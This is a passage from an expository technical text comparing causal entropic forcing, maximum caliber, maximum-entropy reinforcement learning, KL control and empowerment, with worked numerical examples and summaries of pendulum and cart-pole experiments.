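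Hornischer's thesis describes a 2002 experiment by Turner, Cabodi and Craighead in which strands of DNA lay among tiny pillars next to an open area. Once the end of a strand reached the open area, the whole strand slid out from among the pillars, because a strand can take more shapes in the open. Hornischer simulated a particle among pillars and found that its escape times followed roughly the same pattern. He pictures each sampled future as a polymer chain attached to the particle and pressing against the obstacles.

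The analogy explains why such a program works, but the simulation lacks the physical mechanism. As with the polymer described earlier, knocks from the fluid supply the pull on a real chain. The chain cannot pass through a pillar, so obstacles reduce the number of shapes it can take. The simulated particle has no chains attached to it, so a computer has to generate the imaginary paths, measure them and apply the push.

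Colloids, small particles suspended in a fluid, also organize themselves through entropy without calculating anything. Andrecut gives the example of patchy colloids, which assemble into structures with no explicit bonding forces. In his own simulation, walkers moved at random on a grid, without forecasting anything, and stopped while they touched at least two others. They formed long chains, and a cluster spanned the grid once walkers filled about 46 percent of the sites, compared with 59 percent for walkers placed at random and left there. Andrecut attributes this to an attractive entropic force, but the stopping rule may explain much of it, since it traps walkers wherever they meet.

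In ordinary thermodynamics, a polymer's entropy describes the shapes the polymer actually takes. Wissner-Gross and Freer also depart from this by leaving the causal entropic force out of the path entropy, so the forced system does not follow the distribution whose entropy determines the force. This mismatch is awkward for a law of thermodynamics but normal for a controller, which often compares simple simulated futures before choosing a better one.

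Hornischer and colleagues explicitly accept the second interpretation. They call the set of hypothetical paths a "cognitive map" and treat the parameter θ, their counterpart of the causal path temperature, as a measure of an agent's cognitive competence. On this view, the agent's present map determines its next move, so the future does not influence the present. But the agent needs a way to make the map, which a bare particle lacks.

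*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) offers a third reading, in which the principle concerns what an observer knows about a system's future. The observer gives every available future path the same probability, much as a physicist might treat every arrangement of a gas as equally likely. If one final option lies behind door A and three lie behind door B, the observer expects three-quarters of the agents to choose B. This rule avoids Kappen's result because it counts available paths equally instead of weighting them by a fixed noise process. It could be right or wrong as a prediction about animals or people, but it does not require a new physical force.

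### Agents that count what they can reach

The behavior is easy to produce when an agent counts possibilities directly. In the simplest model in Hornischer's thesis, a particle on a grid counts the paths of a given length, called the horizon, that do not hit a wall, and steps in the direction with the most. Near one corner, with a horizon of three steps, 15 paths began with a step up, 15 with a step right, and 9 each with a step down or left. With a horizon of five steps, the particle went from the corner of a ten-by-ten grid to the four central squares and stayed there. With a horizon of four, it wandered over the central four-by-four area because it could no longer detect the walls from there.

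A larger horizon does not always keep the particle near the center. Hornischer also tried scoring random walks by how many different squares they visited. In a five-by-five box, a horizon of 10 kept the particle near the center, but a horizon of 40 pushed it toward the walls. A walk that starts in the center tends to bounce back and cross its own path, whereas one that starts in a corner has more unvisited squares ahead.

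The same scoring rule could move a particle from a small room through a narrow passage into a large one, without any reward for leaving. A particle with a short horizon often failed when the passage was more than two squares long, because its horizon covered the cramped passage but not the room beyond. A particle moving purely at random did get through. With longer horizons, the particle reached the large room much faster.

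Other researchers have replaced path entropy with quantities that depend on how a system responds to disturbance. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* uses the rate at which nearby paths separate when the controller does not react to the difference between them. If a deviation doubles at every step, the rate is 1 bit per step. An upright body is unstable in this way, but a good controller can keep it upright. In simulation, an agent that maximized this rate got a humanoid figure to right itself, which earlier methods without external rewards had failed to do. The rate does not depend on the strength of the noise, so Kappen's argument does not apply to it.

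In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) describe a closer relative of the 2013 proposal, which they call "kicked" causal entropic forcing. It gives the system one deliberate kick at the start and measures how much the later states reveal about that kick. This separates the variety that an agent causes from the variety that chance would have produced anyway. In their approximation, the result depends on how sensitive later states are to the kick, so it can differ between a hanging pole and an upright one.

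Their calculation also includes noise in the observation of each state. If an observer could see every state exactly, the first state after the kick would already contain all the information about the kick that later states could provide. If the noise in the dynamics were also uniform and the kick equally effective everywhere, the score would be the same from every starting point, and the force would vanish again.

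## How does path entropy relate to maximum caliber and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning?

Researchers in several fields maximize the entropy of paths without proposing a new force. Physicists do it to estimate how likely each path is when they have measured only a few averages. Machine-learning researchers do it to model people's choices and to train agents. The equations look similar, but only some of these researchers treat entropy as something a system acts to increase.

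### Inferring paths from averages

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes recast statistical physics as a way to draw conclusions from incomplete information. Of all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, he chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something the facts do not support. *Maximum caliber*, a name Jaynes coined around 1980, applies this rule to distributions over paths.

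Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Principles of maximum entropy and maximum caliber in statistical physics*, explain the method with the roads from New York to Chicago. An observer knows the average rate at which cars arrive and wants to estimate the traffic on every route. Let p_C be the probability of path C, and let A_C be some quantity that the observer can average over paths, such as travel time. The observer maximizes

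H = −Σ p_C log p_C

while keeping Σ p_C = 1 and Σ p_C A_C = Ā, where Ā is the measured average. At the maximum, no small shift of probability between paths can raise the entropy without breaking a constraint. This requires log p_C to equal a constant plus λA_C, so

p_C = exp(λA_C) / Q

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ has the value that makes the predicted average equal the measured one. Q is the sum of exp(λA_C) over all paths, and dividing by Q makes the probabilities add up to 1.

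Suppose three roads take 1, 2 and 3 hours. If the average trip takes 2 hours, λ is zero and each road has a probability of 1/3. If the average is 11/7 hours, or about 94 minutes, each extra hour halves the probability, and the roads have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A split of 5/7, 0 and 2/7 would give the same average, but nothing in the data justifies ruling out the middle road.

An observer may also have a prior expectation q_C for each path. Dixit, Wagoner and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Caliber*, then maximize −Σ p_C log(p_C/q_C), which gives the solution q_C exp(λA_C)/Q. This distribution stays as close to q_C as the data allow. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) points out that with finitely many states, maximizing plain entropy amounts to choosing a uniform q_C.

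Fick's law gives the average flow of particles from a crowded region to an emptier one. Maximum caliber also predicts how much this flow fluctuates when there are few particles, and Dixit and colleagues report that measurements matched the predicted bell curve.

### Dewar's path information entropy

Dewar (2003), in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, applied Jaynes's method to systems with energy or matter constantly flowing through them, such as a planet's atmosphere. His *path information entropy* is the same sum, taken over microscopic paths Γ:

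S_I = −Σ p_Γ ln p_Γ

Dewar interprets this as the logarithm of the number of paths whose probability is not negligible. Maximizing it therefore finds the large-scale history that the greatest number of microscopic paths could produce. His constraints include the average starting densities of energy and mass and the average flows across the system's boundary. For a steady state, he derived

p_Γ ∝ exp(τσ_Γ/2k_B)

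where τ is the duration and σ_Γ is the rate at which path Γ produces thermodynamic entropy. A path that produces entropy is therefore exponentially more likely than the same path run backward. Entropy production belongs to a single path, whereas path entropy measures how probability is spread over many.

*Comment on an information theoretic approach* argues that Dewar's derivation rests on a physically unrealistic assumption. In *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, Dewar (2009) tentatively suggested that maximum entropy production is not a physical principle. He considered it equivalent to Jaynes's procedure, which passively translates physical assumptions into predictions.

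Wissner-Gross and Freer describe causal path entropy as a special form of path information entropy, restricted so that it has a slope at the present state. But Dewar maximizes path information entropy because an observer should not assume more than the evidence supports. That doesn't explain why a system would move in the direction that increases causal path entropy.

### Forecasting paths and seeking them

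Maximum caliber varies the probabilities of the paths to maximize path entropy, given what the observer knows. With a causal entropic force, the system's dynamics determine those probabilities. Path entropy then depends on the starting point, and the force pushes the system toward starting points with higher entropy.

If the observer learns that every car takes the shortest road, the entropy of the forecast falls to zero. This is pure gain for a forecaster, but an agent that wants varied futures has lost all but one of them. Dewar regards a failed forecast as informative because it reveals constraints that nobody had taken into account, whereas if an object fails to move toward states of higher path entropy, the simplest conclusion is that no causal entropic force acts on it.

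Maximum caliber only predicts how likely each path is, but engineers can choose to make that prediction an agent's goal. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) starts with a maximum caliber problem and derives the most varied distribution of paths before considering which actions could produce it. It then adds control so that the agent explores in roughly this way.

### Ziebart's causal entropy

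*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations, such as the routes that drivers choose, but many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this by considering only policies that match averages in the data, as in maximum caliber, and choosing the one with the most varied actions.

Their measure leaves out part of the path entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the split, which without discounting and from a given starting state is

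path entropy = Σ H(A_t|S_t) + Σ H(S_{t+1}|S_t, A_t)

The first sum is *action entropy*, the unpredictability of the agent's choice in each state. The second is *state entropy*, the unpredictability of the next state once the action is fixed. *Causal entropy* is the first sum alone. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second a "bonus entropy" that comes from the randomness of the environment.

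Suppose button A always opens the same door, and button B opens one of eight other doors at random. Maximizing causal entropy means pressing each button half the time, while maximizing path entropy means pressing B eight times out of nine, so that all nine outcomes are equally likely. This preference for B would be reckless if some of the eight doors were dangerous, so Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy whenever chance affects what happens next. In a deterministic world, the second sum is zero and the two measures agree.

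The 2013 paper cites *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), but "causal" has different meanings in the two papers. Ziebart and colleagues use it to mean that an action may depend only on information revealed so far. For Wissner-Gross and Freer, it means that the paths are consequences of the present state, and the entropy of those paths includes any contribution from chance.

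In *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) tested such models on data that included more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving. The models treat drivers as if variety were part of their reward. Gleave and Toyer explain that this lets the models account for imperfect choices as random mistakes. A good fit to taxi routes is therefore not evidence that drivers like to keep their routes open.

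*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the method to mean-field games, which model very large populations by letting each member respond to the crowd as a whole. It replaces the discounted sum of action entropy with the long-run average per step, and again treats the result as the least biased explanation of observed behavior.

### The soft Bellman equation

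*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* uses the same entropy to train an agent. The agent maximizes the expected sum of

r(s, a) + αH(A|s)

over time, where r is the reward for taking action a in state s. The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of action entropy is worth.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the value of its best action. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. With the entropy term, the best action no longer gets all the probability, and the equation becomes "soft":

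Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ⟨V(s′)⟩

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Q(s, a) is the value of an action, V(s) is the value of a state, γ is the discount factor, and the brackets denote an average over the possible next states s′. The sum is over the available actions. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α).

For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 3, the ordinary value of the state is 3. With α set to 1 and everything measured in bits, so that powers of 2 replace exp, the soft value is log₂(2 + 8), or about 3.32, and the agent takes the better action four times out of five. As α shrinks toward 0, the soft value approaches 3 and the agent almost always takes the better action.

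*Soft actor-critic*, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies these equations to problems too large for a table of states. One neural network, the critic, learns to estimate Q, and another, the actor, learns the policy. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes a later refinement that automatically adjusts α to keep the policy's entropy near a preset target, which balances trying new actions against using ones that already work. An agent trained this way has little in common with one that always seeks more options, because α falls once the policy's entropy exceeds the target.

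In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the probabilities of whole paths have the same exponential form as in maximum caliber. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the trained agent's probability for a path as the path's original probability multiplied by exp(R/α) and rescaled, where R is the total reward along the path. Total reward replaces the measured quantity A_C, and 1/α replaces λ, but λ is determined by data while α is set by the designer or a tuning rule. The formula also requires that the agent can reweight paths freely, which it cannot do if some of the environment's transitions are random.

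### Taking the reward away

Set every reward to zero in a deterministic world, count a fixed number of steps without discounting, and set α to 1. In bits, the soft Bellman equation reduces to

V_T(s) = log₂ Σ 2^V_{T−1}(s′)

where T is the number of steps left and V₀ is zero. With one step left, 2^V is the number of available moves. With two steps left, it is the sum of the numbers of moves available from each neighboring state. By the same reasoning at every further step, 2^V is the number of paths, provided that different actions lead to different states. The value of a state is therefore the logarithm of the number of paths from it.

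The line of five sites described earlier, with blocked moves removed, shows how this works. Sites 4 and 5 mirror sites 2 and 1.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of one-step paths | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of two-step paths | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Highest achievable two-step path entropy | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| Two-step path entropy of undirected motion | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |

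The 1.58 bits at site 2 is log₂ 3, which the agent achieves only by making all three paths equally likely. Two of them begin with a step inward, so the agent moves inward with probability 2/3, whereas a token drifting at random would do so half the time. The agent's probability of moving inward stays at 2/3 for any longer horizon, because site 3 always has twice as many paths as site 1.

Undirected entropy measures how varied an agent's futures would be without steering, while the soft value measures the most variety that steering could produce. An agent that follows the best policy has the same distribution of futures that its soft value is based on. This removes the mismatch in the 2013 theory, where the force changes the motion but is left out of the entropy that determines the force.

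Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning only partly avoids Kappen's objection. The agent's own choices replace the fixed noise, so path entropy can differ between states even in a world without noise. But if a blocked move leaves the agent in place, every site again has an entropy of 2 bits, and the agent has no preference among them. In general, an agent that maximizes action entropy is indifferent between states whenever every state offers the same number of actions.

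Many robots are in this position, because their motors accept the same range of commands whether they are standing or lying down. Without a reward, soft actor-critic's objective would simply favor random commands, unless a fall ended the episode. In that case, it could favor either staying upright or falling. The entropy of an even choice from a continuous range is the logarithm of the range's width, which is negative for widths below 1. An agent earning negative entropy at every step would do better to fall and end the episode.

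An observer using maximum caliber could arrive at the same 2/3. If the observer knows only that the token will make two permitted moves from site 2, the least biased forecast gives each path a probability of 1/3. But if the token then stepped inward only half the time, the observer would add that average as a constraint and revise the forecast, while the agent would take it as a sign that it was choosing badly.

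Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, extend the equation to endless futures and uncertain outcomes:

V(s) = α ln Σ exp[(βH(S′|s, a) + γ⟨V(s′)⟩)/α]

The new weight β sets how much state entropy counts. For a discount factor below 1, the equation provably has exactly one solution, which is the best value any policy can achieve. The equation is the mathematical basis of the maximum occupancy principle, the theory that agents act to maximize the discounted entropy of their future actions and states.

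With discounting, the value is no longer a plain count of paths, because later branches count for less. The same is true when outcomes are random. Suppose β is zero, there is no discounting, and an action leads with equal probability to a state with two further paths or one with eight. The action's value is the average of 1 bit and 3 bits. That is 2 bits, the same as if the action always led to a state with four paths, although the average number of paths is five.

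### Paying to depart from a default

*KL control* penalizes an agent for departing from a default way of moving. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy. Emanuel Todorov developed the approach for Markov decision processes and Kappen for continuous motion, where the divergence becomes the quadratic penalty on steering in Kappen's comment.

In Todorov's version, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. If q(s′|s) is the default probability of moving from s to s′, the value satisfies

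exp V(s) = exp r(s) × Σ q(s′|s) exp V(s′)

The equation is linear in the unknowns exp V(s), so it is much easier to solve than the ordinary Bellman equation. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) puts Todorov's models and soft actor-critic in one framework based on long-run average reward plus entropy, and presents this framework as the clearest connection between reinforcement learning and statistical mechanics.

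Suppose that undirected motion is the default on the five-site line and that reaching site 4 in two steps earns 1 bit of reward. From site 2, the three paths have default probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The reward doubles the weight of the path to site 4, and rescaling gives probabilities of 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The agent therefore moves inward three times out of five. With no reward, it would follow the default.

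Maximum caliber with a reference distribution leads to the same calculation. *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (2015) describes maximum caliber as minimizing relative entropy between paths under a constraint, and connects this to optimal control. It also gives a probabilistic justification for the method, which it calls otherwise ad hoc.

### Absolute and relative entropy

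A natural choice of default is to take every available action with equal probability. Penalizing distance from such an even-handed policy might seem equivalent to rewarding variety, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that it removes the preference for states with more actions. If a state offers |A(s)| actions, the negative of the relative entropy is

H(A|s) − ln |A(s)|

The second term subtracts the state's maximum possible entropy, so the highest possible score is zero in every state, regardless of how many actions are available.

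At site 2, an even choice gains 1 bit of action entropy and loses 1 bit for having two actions, so it scores zero. Moving inward with probability 2/3 would gain 0.92 bits and still lose 1, a net loss of 0.08 bits. The agent could not recover this loss later, because site 3 has no higher value than site 1, so it moves at random again. It would not avoid the pit on the three-by-three board either, since staying in the pit also scores zero.

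Within one state, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so they rank the immediate choices identically. But the constant varies from state to state, so the objectives diverge for an agent that looks ahead. Adding a relative-entropy term to keep a policy close to a default therefore doesn't give the policy a reason to seek more options.

The result depends on the default being uniform over actions. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) shows that in a deterministic setting, maximum-entropy training is the same as training with a relative-entropy penalty if the default makes every path equally likely. Such a default already moves inward from site 2 with probability 2/3. An agent that followed it would seem to favor open states, but the preference would come from the default. The connection is less clear in random environments, according to the paper,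 because no policy can make all paths equally likely when chance controls some transitions.

### Entropy under constraints

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) tries to describe several theories of motivation in these terms, including empowerment and active inference. Active inference holds that agents act to gather evidence for their own model of the world, which includes the states they expect to occupy. On Kiefer's reading, both theories favor variety within limits. In empowerment, the agent's actions must reliably determine what it observes, and in active inference, the observations must fit the agent's model.

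The maximum occupancy principle has no such explicit limit, but Kiefer argues that it has an implicit one, because its equations already separate an agent and its possible actions from the rest of the world. This seems right, and the treatment of blocked moves on the five-site line shows how much such modeling choices matter.

The theories share a framework but are not interchangeable, and their limits can even require opposite signs in the same equation. Kiefer notes that a negative β would make an occupancy-maximizing agent prefer actions with predictable results while still varying its choices. This approximates empowerment, but he acknowledges that it departs from the spirit of the maximum occupancy principle.

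## How does empowerment differ from path entropy?

Path entropy counts variety in possible futures from any source, while empowerment counts only the variety that an agent's own actions account for. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

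One starting point for empowerment was the board game Othello, whose players made a breakthrough when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting moves doesn't measure control, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

### Actions as messages

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world to its own sensors. If Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the sensor reading that follows, *n-step empowerment* is

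E = max I(Aⁿ; S′)

where the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the sequences. For an agent that senses everything, S′ is simply the state.

The mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes depends on the agent's habits. It is zero for an agent that always takes the same action, even if other actions would lead to different outcomes. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the maximum over all probability distributions of actions. This maximum is the channel capacity, which describes what the agent could do from its current state.

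High empowerment requires both varied outcomes and actions with predictable results, because mutual information equals H(S′) − H(S′|A). The table compares four rooms, each with four actions that the agent chooses with equal probability. All figures are in bits.

| Room | What the actions do | Outcome entropy | Outcome entropy, given the action | Empowerment | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
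| Reliable | Each leads to its own outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled | All lead at random to the same eight outcomes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Paired | Each leads at random to one of its own two outcomes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dead end | All lead to the same outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximized outcome entropy would value the scrambled room and the paired room equally, even though its actions make no difference in the scrambled room. Tiomkin and colleagues give the example of a television screen showing white noise. An agent that wanted varied end states would stay in front of the screen, but the flicker doesn't increase the agent's empowerment unless it can control the pixels.

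Action entropy is the same in all four rooms, so it can't be used to identify the dead end. Path entropy adds the entropy of the outcome given the action, which brings the totals to 2, 5, 3 and 2 bits. The scrambled room scores well above the others, and the dead end ties with the reliable room.

The measures also differ on redundant actions. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page matters, so they treat the two actions as one. If the agent also feels which hand is moving, the results differ and the actions count separately. A dead end with a thousand useless buttons would have an empowerment of zero, while its action entropy could reach almost 10 bits.

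### Finding the best mix of actions

In a deterministic world, H(S′|A) is zero, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach. With noise, the best mix of actions is usually less obvious, and the standard way to find it is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972.

As Salge and colleagues describe it, the algorithm can start with all actions equally likely. For each action, it calculates how far that action's outcomes depart from the average:

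d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

Here p(s′) is the probability of an outcome under the current mix of actions. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats. It estimates the capacity as the average of d(a) under the current mix, and stops when this estimate barely changes.

Suppose button 1 always opens door 1, button 2 always opens door 2, and button 3 opens either door at random. With an equal mix, each door opens half the time. The value of d is 1 bit for each reliable button and zero for button 3, so the estimate is 2/3 of a bit. The next mix is 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, with an estimate of 0.8 bits. The next two estimates are 0.89 and 0.94 bits, and they approach 1 bit as button 3's share of the mix approaches zero.

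The amount of computation grows quickly because the number of sequences multiplies with every step. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are nearly 10 million ten-step sequences. Continuous states are harder still because a program has to estimate the sums by sampling, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged the algorithm unsuitable for a robot that must calculate as it moves.

In a continuous world without noise, an agent could encode any amount of information in the decimal places of a single movement, so its empowerment would be infinite. Rounding the sensor readings makes empowerment finite but can create false differences between positions. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach two different readings, but from 1.0 only one, even though the line is the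 same everywhere. The usual remedy is to assume some noise and limit the strength of the actions.

### Routes and destinations

Path entropy adds up over time, but empowerment generally does not, because different routes can end in the same place. For an agent that steps left or right on an endless line, both quantities are 1 bit after one step. After ten steps, there are 1,024 possible paths, so path entropy is 10 bits, but only 11 possible positions, so empowerment is 3.46 bits.

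The three-by-three board with a pit in the bottom-right corner gives these figures for two steps:

| Starting square | Paths | Highest path entropy | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 21 | 4.39 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Top middle | 15 | 3.91 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Beside the pit | 13 | 3.70 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Top-left corner | 11 | 3.46 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
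| Pit | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The center scores highest on both measures. The squares beside the pit have fewer paths than the top middle square but the same empowerment, because empowerment depends only on which final states are reachable, and the pit counts as one of them.

Unlike action entropy, empowerment here does not depend on how the model treats walls. Allowing blocked moves that leave the agent in place does not change the number of squares it can reach, because bumping into a wall has the same result as standing still.

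A long horizon can make empowerment useless as a guide. In four steps, the agent can reach all nine squares from anywhere outside the pit, so every square but the pit has an empowerment of 3.17 bits. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. The number of paths, however, still varies from square to square.

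Empowerment measured over a shorter horizon can still reflect features of the wider world. In a ten-by-ten maze, the agent could reach 11 squares in five steps from the worst positions and 46 from the best. Salge and colleagues report that positions with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This relationship can fail if something important lies just beyond the horizon.

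In a deterministic world, empowerment therefore equals the highest achievable path entropy if every path ends in a different sensor reading, as in the reliable room, or if the sensors record the whole path. But an agent that could sense every action it had taken would score the same in every state that offered the same choice of action sequences.

### What the agent can sense and know

Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive, directly or indirectly. If a neurosurgeon sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient never perceives the result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues chose this restriction so that the measure would depend only on the agent's sensors and actuators, not on what an all-seeing observer would regard as control.

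Salge and colleagues summarize a test of five-step empowerment on a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment was higher near the box. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same everywhere. A box the agent could not move lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's way, whether or not the agent could sense it.

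Path entropy would not change near the movable box, even if the agent could see it. The agent's route already determines where the box goes, so the box adds no new paths. Empowerment is higher near a visible box because two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose two levers open two doors, but a coin flip decides which lever opens which. If the agent doesn't know how the coin landed, its empowerment is zero, because each lever is equally likely to open either door. If it knows, its empowerment is 1 bit. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, demonstrated a similar effect with a Sony AIBO robot dog. The robot tilted its head at random and measured distances with an infrared sensor, while an experimenter repeatedly placed a book in front of it and took the book away. Knowing whether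 the book was there increased the robot's empowerment.

The original measure is *open-loop*: the agent picks its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a lamp shows how the coin landed, but only after the first of two steps, and only the second pull opens a door. Open-loop empowerment is still zero, even though an agent that watched the lamp could choose which door to open. Philippe Capdepuy therefore extended the definition to *closed-loop* agents, which can react to what they observe between actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from this version, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies it to whole trajectories of a person who shares an environment with a robot.

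Because empowerment depends on the body, an agent can also raise it by changing its body. In another of their 2008 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design sensors for an agent at various distances from a signal source, with four-step empowerment as the main measure of fitness. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best designs were clusters of detectors that registered roughly where the source was. From 12 cells onward, they were arcs that registered only its direction. Path entropy could not have guided the sensors' evolution, because the entropy of the agent's path across the grid would have been the same with any of them.

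### Generalized empowerment

Empowerment usually concerns a run of actions and the single state that follows. Tiomkin and colleagues generalize it to

C = max I(states from step T_a + ΔT to step T_e; actions from step 0 to step T_a − 1)

T_a is the number of steps on which the agent acts, ΔT is the wait before observation starts, and T_e is the last step observed. Different settings give different measures:

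| Measure | When the agent acts | What counts as the result |
|---|---|---|
| Original empowerment | At every step up to the horizon | The last state |
| "Kicked" causal entropic forcing | At the first step only | Every later state up to the horizon |
| Controlled Lyapunov exponent | At the first step only | One state in the distant future |

Kicked causal entropic forcing has T_a = 1 and ΔT = 0. Despite its name, it is closer to empowerment than to the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed. It excludes variety that the agent does not control, so it would be zero in the scrambled room.

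To compute these quantities, Tiomkin and colleagues assume that actions and disturbances are small. They first calculate the path the system would follow with neither. They then work out how far a slight push at one step would shift each later state, by multiplying together the effects of the steps in between. The results form a matrix F, and a set of small actions δa shifts the later states by

δx = F δa + noise

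The approximation is linear only around one path. F depends on the starting state, so the method can still distinguish a hanging pendulum from an upright one.

With noise that follows a bell curve, the problem has a standard solution from communication engineering. F separates into independent channels, each linking one pattern of pushes to one pattern of later changes. The capacity is

C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρ_i σ_i), with Σ σ_i = P

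where ρ_i is the gain of channel i relative to the noise, σ_i is the power that the agent puts into it, and P is the total power available. Base-2 logarithms would give the answer in bits.

Engineers find the best division of power by "water-filling", which gives more power to stronger channels and uses a weaker one only when the total power is high enough. For channels with gains of 4 and 1 and a total power of 0.5, the best division puts all the power into the stronger channel. With a total power of 1, it puts 0.875 into the stronger channel and 0.125 into the weaker one.

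The link to Lyapunov exponents comes from how small pushes grow. A *Lyapunov exponent* measures the average rate at which nearby paths separate. The controlled version counts only separations that the agent's actions can start. Suppose a push shifts the next state by 1 unit and the shift then doubles at every step, as it might near an upright pole. After three steps the shift is 4 units, and the gain, which depends on its square, is 16. With a power of 1 and observation noise of variance 1, the capacity is ½ log₂ 17, or about 2 bits. Over long horizons, each further doubling adds about 1 bit. If the shift halved at every step instead, the capacity after three steps would be only 0.04 bits.

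That growth occurs only if the noise comes mainly from observation. If equally strong random pushes also hit the system at every step, the unstable dynamics would amplify them along with the agent's push, and the capacity would level off at about 0.4 bits. The unstable state would still score higher, because the capacity near the stable one would fall toward zero.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the same basic method for a single agent, then extends it to several. The designer picks a sensor that determines which parts of the state the agent tries to control, adds observation noise, and divides the power by water-filling.

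### Balancing poles

In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. For each state, they followed all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and calculated how much information the pushes could carry into the pole's final angle. At each step, the agent then chose the push leading to the state with the highest expected empowerment.

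This was enough to balance the pole, although nobody had given the agent that task. Beyond a certain angle, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero, because the pole would fall whatever the agent did. A pole that leaned to one side while moving back toward the vertical scored up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one, but the agent could not reach those states and stay in them.

The pole fell onto the cart if the agent lost control, so this experiment did not test whether empowerment could raise a hanging pole. Tiomkin and colleagues did test that, with a 1-kilogram weight on a 1-meter rod. The motor's maximum torque of 1 newton-meter was about a tenth of what it takes to hold the rod horizontal, so the agent had to swing the weight back and forth to build up enough energy to raise it.

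The agent brought the pendulum upright with all three measures in the table, taking about 13 seconds with the original empowerment and about 10 seconds with either of the other two. It then kept the pendulum there with very small torques. The maps of empowerment across angles and speeds resembled the value function that engineers obtain by explicitly rewarding the upright position.

The horizon in the newer experiment was only half a second. Wissner-Gross and Freer's condition would have required a horizon longer than 1.2 seconds, the time a pendulum of this size takes to swing through a semicircle. The agent did not need to foresee the whole swing, because each small increase in sensitivity led it toward the next.

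The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. It also raised a pole on a 10-kilogram cart using a force of at most 1 newton. Because the agent knew the equations of motion, these tests show that the measure can guide control, but not that an agent could learn to control an unfamiliar system this way. Tiomkin and colleagues doubted that always taking the best next step would work for something as complex as a humanoid robot.

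A later comparison supports that doubt. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, which Tiomkin co-wrote, scores each system from 0 for hanging to 1 for fully upright. Empowerment with the linear approximation scored 0.9996 on the cart and pole, but 0.54 on a double pendulum, 0.34 on a triple pendulum and 0.40 on a humanoid figure. This double pendulum had its motor at the base, so it was a different test from the earlier one. The empowerment agent also lacked the planning method that its main rival used, so part of the gap may be due to poorer planning rather than a flaw in the measure.

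### Possible and actual variety

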